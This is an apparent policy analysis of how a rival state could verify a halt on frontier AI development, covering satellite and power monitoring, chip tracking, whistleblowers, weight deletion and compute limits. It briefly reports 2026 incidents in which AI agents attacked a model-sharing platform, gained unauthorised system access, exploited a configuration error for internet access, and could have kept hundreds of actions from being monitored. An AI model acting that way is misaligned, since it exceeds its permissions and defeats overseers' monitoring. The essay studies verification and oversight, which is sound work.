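Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, judge whether a technology suits arms control by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widespread, a close look exposes many other secrets. Across 24 technologies, they found that states had reached agreements on long-range missiles, which are distinctive and have few uses. States had also accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, because the military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart but the technology is fairly self-contained. Agreements almost always failed to emerge in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology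 is widespread, as with drones and cyber weapons.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that AI in general belongs there but argue that a superintelligence project would not. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and an economy can't depend on a system that nobody has built. They think fairly minor precautions, such as keeping the project's training clusters apart from computers that run military AI, would protect most of what a state wanted to hide.

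Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology is by its physical properties, how states develop it, how they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to another. The size of the largest data centres supports Katzke and Futerman, since few other buildings look like them. The other tests go against Katzke and Futerman. Developers use much the same chips, staff and methods for their next commercial product as they would for a step towards superintelligence. They can reassign a cluster much faster than a shipyard can turn a merchant vessel into a warship. Many businesses rely on today's models and on the companies that improve them, although none relies on superintelligence. A satellite image of a huge data centre shows that its owner could train a frontier model, but not whether it is doing so. Katzke and Futerman concede that distributed training or more efficient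 algorithms could make a project harder to distinguish.

They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a race would be so dangerous that each side would rather stop as long as it believed the other had. This argument applies best to two governments that both want a halt. A leader that stopped only because of a threat might still want to continue, and its rival would know that, so the rival would need better evidence that it had stopped.

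The coercer writes the demand, so it has some influence over how easily forbidden work can be distinguished from permitted work. If it demands that AI chips be switched off, anyone can tell whether a chip is on, but the leader's economy would suffer heavily because AI is so useful to it. A ban on research alone would do relatively little economic harm, but the forbidden work would be hard to distinguish. As a compromise, the coercer could ask the leader to do all its permitted training at a few named sites and only inference everywhere else. The power rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues detect would then be evidence of a violation at any inference site. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can do only inference, which would make the two kinds of site easier to tell apart.

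### What outsiders could check when companies paused

AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026, which gives some idea of what outsiders can see of a halt without inspectors. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued. So did work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had stopped one type of training on some of its models, which doesn't match any of the four meanings of a halt.

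Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post about incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company told the public only afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry to slow down together.

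OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart 22 days later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In that time, 100,000 chips running at full speed could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations.

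Outsiders had no good way to find out sooner. They could have learned little from the data centres' heat and electricity use, because the companies kept serving customers and OpenAI kept some training going. They could have learned little from the lack of a new model either, since companies often release models months after training them. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, but they were looking for security weaknesses, not checking a pause. They found one flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a company's monitoring can miss that much, inspectors would be unwise to rely on its logs alone.

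Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gave investors somewhat better evidence. It revealed that the company had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A company that misleads investors risks being sued, so the claim deserves more trust than a blog post. But the disclosure came late, and a government could hide a project by keeping it out of companies that file such documents.

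None of these companies was trying to convince a hostile government, and they could have provided more evidence if needed. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The company had also agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Because Amodei gave dates, outsiders know which weeks to watch. A power meter at Anthropic's data centres could show whether any large training run was under way then, but not whether the run was for the postponed model or for one the company was still free to train.

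## Finding projects that were never declared

The IAEA missed Iraq's secret enrichment work before the 1991 Gulf War because its inspectors visited only declared sites, about twice a year. Some of the work went on in buildings they had no right to enter, on the same campus as the ones they inspected. Cameras and power meters at declared data centres would leave the same gap. A leader with a secret AI project would get the same clean report on its declared sites as one that had really stopped, so its rival would learn nothing from it about the rest of the country.

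Inspecting declared sites at least forces a cheat to find chips, electricity and staff somewhere else. How easily a rival could notice these resources depends largely on how big the secret project has to be.

### How big a hidden project would have to be

To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a state needs chips that can together perform about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100 can perform about 10^15, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of full speed, each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the state needs about 29,000 of them.

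An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, which is twice what the chip draws alone. At that rate, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts. Other estimates of the overhead are lower. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, which would put 29,000 at about 35 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only a hundredth of the chips and power.

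| Size of run | H100s needed | Power with H100s | Power with newer chips | Proposed treaties with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.08 MW | One |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.8 MW | One |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 8 MW | None |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | 80 MW | Two |

The last column counts the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that would ban training above each size. The figures for newer chips come from Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, which projects that future hardware with the capacity of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 0.27 kilowatts for each H100 it replaces. A state would also need fewer of the newer chips. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one B200, a later Nvidia chip, does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so fewer than 12,000 would be enough for the 10^26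 FLOP run.

A state willing to wait a year instead of 100 days would need less hardware and power, about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts. Better training methods reduce these requirements further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years, and the coercer's old limit would be about ten times too high to catch the project.

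### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites are good at finding large data centres because these sites have to get rid of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

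Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit. An intelligence agency could presumably do better, but nobody had tried to hide these sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

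On these figures, satellite images would probably reveal a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s in a single undisguised building. The same run on the projected hardware would need 8 megawatts, just below the size at which Clymer's software began to miss facilities. Chip performance per watt has been improving by about 1.6 times a year, according to Scher and Thiergart, which is enough to cut the power needed for a run from 40 megawatts to 10 in three years. A verification system based on power use would therefore become less useful during a long halt, unless the halt also stopped the production of better chips.

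A data centre uses electricity at a steady rate day and night, unlike an office, so a utility's billing records can reveal one that a satellite misses. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also use power steadily, as do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. A data centre that draws only 100 kilowatts is hard to pick out from millions of ordinary commercial customers. The records also belong to utilities in the target's own country, so a rival could rely on them only if it could tell that they were complete.

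### Chips that are already missing

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips. Most of the world's data centres are not used for AI, and inspectors would not have to work out which ones were suspicious if they followed every chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if inspectors controlled all new production, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement.

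That first search would be large. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts worldwide, Epoch AI, a research group, had matched 15 percent to particular large data centres and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Better research could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could support more than thirty training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Nobody thinks one government has all of them, but a coercer couldn't easily show that its rival didn't have the roughly 3 percent needed for one run.

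Smuggling gives some idea of how well a determined government can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought in computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Its 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because most smuggling may never come to light. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have discovered between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, with a middle guess of 25 percent. It bases that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is not a measurement of how often anyone catches chip smugglers.

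Comparing records can expose missing chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of 50,000 helps investigators decide whom to question, but it doesn't prove where the chips went, and the allegations of smuggling remain unproven. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, but only in shipments they were already investigating.

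In these cases Washington was looking for chips that American companies had designed. A coercer would be in a weaker position if the leader's own companies designed the chips, because the leader would hold the best sales records. The coercer would have to compare those records with ones from factories and memory makers in other countries.

A state might also learn to make its own advanced chips outside the supply chain that others can watch. Chinese scientists have built a prototype of the machine that etches the finest circuits, which so far only the Dutch company ASML sells. Some of ASML's former engineers worked on it under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The prototype was finished in early 2025 and filled nearly a whole factory floor, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’*, but the public didn't learn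 of it until Reuters revealed it that December. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

### People who know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists eight ways to find or discourage covert AI projects, in rough order of promise, starting with whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme could offer asylum to informants and their families, since someone who exposes a government's secret project would have trouble staying in the country.

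Suppose 500 people understand what a secret project is for, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 39 percent in the first year and 78 percent over three years. With 50 people, it is 5 percent in the first year. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which is unlikely in a team chosen for loyalty.

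Intelligence agencies could also intercept messages, follow payments for chips and watch whom a suspected project hires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of people who matter to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough for an agency to notice when a group of them changes jobs together. A sudden stop in publishing can reveal a project too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. During an AI halt, though, thousands of researchers would stop publishing for innocent reasons, so an agency would have to find out where they had gone.

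Inspectors could interview researchers, as they can at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but a researcher is unlikely to expose a state secret with an official in the room. Lie detectors wouldn't solve this, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, though inspectors might still use the results to decide whom to question again.

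The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this rule. An AI agreement could copy it, perhaps with an international judge approving each search. The rule's value would depend on inspectors knowing where to look. If a hidden site could be in any of 1,000 buildings and inspectors chose 20 at random, they would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. With a good tip they might need only one visit, but requesting that visit could reveal to the target who gave the tip.

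The other ideas on the list are sting operations against people willing to join a secret project or sell it chips, and public orders from leaders to obey the ban. Both would work better against a rogue company than against a government. The paper's informal estimate that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level also fits a company better, because the threat of prison does little to deter researchers whose government has ordered the work.

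### How long secret weapons programmes lasted

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions within a year, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

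Biopreparat and its military partners employed tens of thousands of people. Even if only a thousand understood the purpose of the work, the hypothetical informing rate of 0.1 percent a year would have produced about one informant a year. Loyalty, fear and closed borders evidently kept the real rate far lower, and nobody was offering Soviet scientists a well-advertised reward for informing.

Iraq hid its main uranium enrichment programme from about 1982 until 1991. The programme used large electromagnets, a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the main plant, at Tarmiya, without knowing what it was for. That summer a defector described the programme, and inspectors photographed trucks hurrying the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning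 shots. The programme might have stayed hidden longer if Iraq had not lost the Gulf War.

Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American satellites photographed the building, but analysts couldn't tell what was inside. Early in 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the interior, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush refused to bomb it, partly for that reason, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The AI equivalent would be finding a hidden building full of chips without knowing what they were computing.

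In each case, an insider or a look inside the building provided information that satellites could not. These three programmes are famous partly because they stayed hidden for so long, so they don't show how long programmes stay hidden on average. Rivals found other programmes sooner, and some may never have come to light.

For AI, the speed of discovery matters as much as its likelihood. If watchers have a 50 percent chance each year of finding a secret project, they have only a 17 percent chance of finding it during a 100-day training run. If the state first needs a year to build the site and collect the chips, the chance of discovery before the run ends rises to 59 percent. At 10 percent a year, closer to the pace in these three cases, the chances are 3 and 13 percent. A coercer would therefore do better to look for preparations than to wait for signs of training. The coercer would also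 have less time if its rival had gathered the chips before the ultimatum.

### Published estimates for AI

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has tried to estimate how many AI chips a state could hide. Its scenario *Plan A* imagines the United States and China agreeing to put all their AI chips in data centres that both can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips by inspecting the giant data centres and tracing the rest through customer records. A state that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage from them.

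A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed version. The group is 80 percent confident that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both sides acted competently, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

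Even 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in the earlier count is about 300,000, ten times as many as the run of 10^26 FLOP needs. The group is therefore reassured mainly by its estimate that such a project would take more than a decade, which assumes that the agreement starts early. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that covert projects are much more worrying if the halt begins after AI has started to speed up its own development. A lagging state would probably be most tempted to make a nuclear threat at that point. But if the ultimatum came as a surprise, the leader would have less than a year to divert chips.

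Models of secret nuclear programmes don't provide a better estimate of the chance of detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) sets this chance to match the IAEA's goal of catching 90 percent of significant diversions of nuclear material, and infers that inspectors would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment. But diversion means taking material from a stock that inspectors already measure, so a goal for catching it is a poor guide to how often they would find an undeclared plant, and inspectors in Iraq missed one for years.

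### How a state could help its rival look

The leader could offer to search its own territory and report what it found. If it found an illegal project and shut it down in front of foreign inspectors, that would be some evidence that the government was not running the project, since it would otherwise have avoided finding it. A report that it had found nothing would be very weak evidence that no project existed, because a cheating government would issue the same report and an honest one might not know what one of its own agencies or companies was hiding. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends that international bodies carry out searches.

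A leader that had really stopped could do more by making any cheating easier to catch. It could move all its AI chips to a short list of sites, so that a cluster found anywhere else would be a violation whatever it was computing. It could hand over its chip purchase records before learning which records its rival already had. A cheat would then not know which false entries might contradict records a supplier had given the rival. The leader could also let researchers travel abroad with their families and speak to inspectors there, which a government hiding a project would be reluctant to allow.

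American and Russian arms treaties offer a model for monitoring by satellite. From SALT I in 1972 to New START, they forbade each side to interfere with the other's remote monitoring. Under the 1991 START treaty, one side could also ask the other to bring its mobile missile launchers into the open so that satellites could count them. Similarly, a state accused of running a secret data centre could open the building within hours and let inspectors check it for AI chips.

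A state would have to open buildings that its rival chose, including some it would much rather keep closed. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule would stop a cheating state from simply refusing entry, but it would also count against an honest state that was protecting a missile factory.

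## Copied models and research that needs few chips

Even if a leader had no hidden data centre, it would still have its trained models and the people who know how to build better ones. A coercer would want to know how fast the leader could use them to start again.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

If the coercer demands that the leader destroy its best model, inspectors can watch engineers shred a drive and be sure that the copy on it is gone, but they can't tell whether other copies exist. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) point out in *Proving Erasure* that copying ordinary data is undetectable, so the holder of a file cannot prove that it kept no backup. Inspectors can look for diverted uranium by comparing what went into a plant with what came out, but this doesn't work for files, because copying a file leaves the original intact.

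A popular model exists in many copies even if nobody is cheating. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them to run. A company using 100,000 chips to serve customers could have 4,000 copies loaded at once, as well as its backups.

Computer scientists have found ways for a device to prove that it has wiped its memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the first software version to Perito and Tsudik in 2010. The inspector sends the device a string of random data as large as its memory and checks that the device has stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has no room left for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires the inspector's data to fill the device's entire writable memory at some moment. Sending two terabytes over a link carrying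 ten gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes.

A second machine could defeat the check by storing the string and answering for the device. Most early designs therefore assumed that inspectors had cut the device off from every other machine. The three protocols in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) work even if another machine is helping the device, as long as the connection between them is relatively slow.

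Even a perfect test of this kind shows only that one device held no copy of the weights at one moment. The leader could have copied them to another drive the day before and could reload them an hour later. The test would still be useful for checking a server before it leaves a guarded site.

Quantum physics offers a partial solution to this problem. In Coiteux-Roy and Wolf's protocol, a data owner encodes the data in quantum states, scatters secret trap bits through it, and gives it to someone else to store. Reading the data disturbs the traps. If 1 percent of the bits are traps, a holder who secretly reads 1,000 bits has less than a 1 percent chance of passing the final check, but one who reads a single bit has a 99.5 percent chance. The method can't help with existing AI models, because their developers have always held the weights as ordinary files.

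### Who else might have a copy

A government can order its own laboratories to delete a model and punish officials who disobey. It has less control over a company with backups in several countries, and almost none over a foreign spy who has already stolen a copy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expresses doubt that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. If a copy turned up in a third country, the file would not show whether a thief had taken it before the halt or the leader had deliberately kept it. An honest leader could therefore be accused of keeping a copy it knew nothing about.

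The thief might even be the coercer. In that case, the coercer would still have a copy of the leader's best model after the leader deleted it as demanded. A leader that suspected this would have another reason to doubt that the coercer wanted only safety.

The public has copies too, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. No government can recall those copies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. The lag had been about three months in October 2025. Some tasks show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about 7 months for a visual reasoning test in September 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and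 suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If so, the general lag would be closer to eight months than four.

If these lags held after a halt, anyone could download the equivalent of the leader's deleted model within a year. They might not hold, because open-weight developers can train on closed models' answers and would have nothing new to copy if no better closed models came out. The leader may also have unreleased models that are further ahead. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. A coercer whose own companies publish such models would have to stop those companies as well, or the halt would only help them catch up.

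### What a saved model is worth after a halt

A saved model does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. Running one copy of the two-terabyte model takes 25 H100s and about 35 kilowatts, far less than what the data centres that satellites can identify use. One copy could advise officials or write code for them, but it could not replace a service with millions of users.

With more chips, the leader could improve the model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes an estimate that individual methods applied after initial training usually improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A saved model can also be used to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, a hidden project could reproduce most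 of a 10^26 FLOP model's abilities with about 870 H100s in 100 days, although nobody knows whether the ratio holds for frontier models. Distillation is more useful for matching the original model than for surpassing it.

The most dangerous use of a copied model would be automated AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that a secret project of this kind would need the weights of a capable enough model and unmonitored chips, but it would need few human experts who might inform on it.

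If the leader has deleted the weights, it has to train the model again, and how long that takes depends on how many chips it has kept. The table uses the earlier assumption that an H100 averages 40 percent of full speed. The last column is for a case in which methods improve during the halt, cutting the compute required by a factor of three each year.

| H100s the leader keeps | Time to retrain a 10^26 FLOP model | The same after a two-year halt |
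|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 29,000 | 100 days | 11 days |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 11 months |

Deletion would therefore achieve little if the leader had 100,000 chips, since it could replace the model in a month, but much more if the leader had only 5,000. The coercer can never confirm the deletion, so it should assume that a copy survives and ask how fast the leader could get its chips running again. If inspectors had only sealed the chips, the leader could restart within days, though breaking the seals would give the coercer some warning. If the leader had given up the chips, it would have to buy or build new ones.

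Scher and Thiergart suggest that instead of being deleted, the weights could be kept inside one heavily secured and closely monitored data centre. Inspectors might, for example, limit outgoing data to one gigabyte a day. That would be enough for well over 100 million words of answers, but smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take more than five years. The leader might accept this more readily than deletion because it could keep using its model. It would still have to convince the coercer that no copy had left before the inspectors arrived.

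### Research on eight chips

A leader could stop all large training runs and still search for better ways to train. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing went into the published experiments that introduced 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these methods, as would a cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

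Eight H100 chips cost about $250,000 and need roughly 11 kilowatts, about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. The published experiments behind the Transformer, the design used in almost all of today's large language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could repeat them in 28 hours. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* identifies no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

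Barnett could count only published experiments, so his data leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and private work at companies such as OpenAI. He found that the computing power used to develop new methods was at least doubling each year. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A low cap might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research, though researchers with fewer chips would learn to use them more carefully.

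*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a stronger reason to think that limits on chips would slow research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that the Transformer replaced, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same result. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the Transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimate that an early version of the Transformer was 352 times more efficient than the LSTM. Most other improvements they tested gave a small benefit that didn't change with scale, and together these improved efficiency less than tenfold. They warn that a limit on compute could stop researchers from recognising the best ideas, some of which might make a small model worse.

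The Transformer supports both arguments. A hidden laboratory could have invented it on eight chips and seen its advantage in small tests, but most of the benefit came once companies trained much larger models. Secret research during a halt might likewise give the leader little until it resumed development, and then let it move quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up. In that case, a coercer would have more reason to fear large idle clusters than a few hidden chips.

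But the evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran the older design only at small scale, below 10^17 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and extrapolated to about 10^22, a factor of 100,000. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If a halt ended that expectation, they might look for methods that work well on few chips.

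### How a compute limit wears away

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as better methods let a state get more from each operation. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. With a sixfold yearly fall, it would take only 2.8 × 10^24. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would only just prevent the new model in the first case and would easily permit it in the second.

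Estimates of the rate vary widely. The best-known one, threefold a year, is based on models released between 2012 and 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, and the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold. That paper also compared individual models directly and found reductions of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about ten, but it called this method quite unreliable. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

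MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress at about twentyfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt and is also where Barnett works. At the low end, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a gain of 1.57 times a year, based on training small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. That experiment left out several kinds of progress, including gains that appear only in large models.

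| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run by then | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 4.1 × 10^25 | 11,700 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 290 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 70 | 1.5 |

These rates all come from years when companies were buying more chips and thousands of people were working on the problem, not from a halt. Gundlach and colleagues put progress at small scale as low as twentyfold over a decade, or about 1.35 times a year. A hidden team would probably do worse than the whole industry, but it would only have to reach a level that others had already reached, and it could learn from saved or open-weight models. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, though some people doubt that figure. *Rethinking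 LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with 30.8 million hours, on better chips, for a version of Llama 3 that was no more capable.

The coercer could lower the limit as methods improve, but the leader might see each reduction as a new demand, as Japan saw Roosevelt's additional conditions in 1941. A coercer would do better to put a schedule of reductions into the original terms, say threefold each year. If methods actually improved sixfold each year, the limit would still be four times too high after two years. If they improved only 1.57-fold, the leader would be giving up more than the coercer's safety required. Technical experts from both sides could review and correct the schedule, though they would be arguing over the same uncertain estimates.

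### Policing research itself

The only other way to slow this erosion is to restrict the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, combines both approaches. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and allow clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only at monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP but less than two hours to repeat the original Transformer experiments. The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

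According to a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the treaty would make it illegal to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a country outside the treaty would still risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling there. Former AI developers could get paid jobs in safer fields, so a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them.

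*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how inspectors might check companies whose research is close to what the restrictions forbid. Inspectors could have an office inside the company, as regulators have had at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers before publication, and work in secured rooms without their phones. An AI system could read the company's code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Both sides would have to trust that system, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a user couldn't fool it.

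Inspectors could also screen everything people ask AI models, and everything the models answer, for signs of banned research. Monitoring AI systems this closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but the screening would cover the private questions of millions of users. It would also miss any model running on unmonitored chips.

How much a ban restricts liberty depends heavily on what counts as banned research. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, better data raised efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs raised it only 3.7-fold. A ban that covered only algorithms would therefore miss a large source of progress, but one that covered data would apply to people who filter web pages and write practice problems. Rules for every software engineer would cover tens of millions of people, not just the thousands or tens of thousands who matter most to frontier AI. A screening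 system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the people it watched would flag 100 innocent people out of 10,000 and 100,000 out of 10 million.

A government could use the same powers against its critics or against research it disliked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists political repression and excessive surveillance among the main dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would open some routes to authoritarian rule and could expose sensitive information, though they think the present race towards superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They wrote the treaty for countries that want a halt. People who would accept such rules to prevent a disaster might refuse them if the reason were a foreign government's threat to attack.

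A government determined to cheat could enforce all these rules on its universities and companies while exempting one secret laboratory. The rules would still make cheating harder, because the laboratory would have fewer published ideas to borrow and fewer trained people to recruit. But enforcing them would not prove to the coercer that the government itself had stopped developing AGI.

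## Why inspection can endanger the state that admits it

To show that it had stopped developing AGI, a state leading in AI would have to let its rival see chip records, power readings, training code and any buildings the rival chose. A rival that is threatening to attack could use the same information to plan the attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state can ease that fear by admitting inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to.

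### Enough access, but not too much

In one model, a state could arm, and its rival could respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Both would be better off with a deal in which the state stays unarmed and the rival offers it better terms in return. The state can also let in the rival's inspectors. Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but what they see may give the rival an advantage if the two end up fighting.

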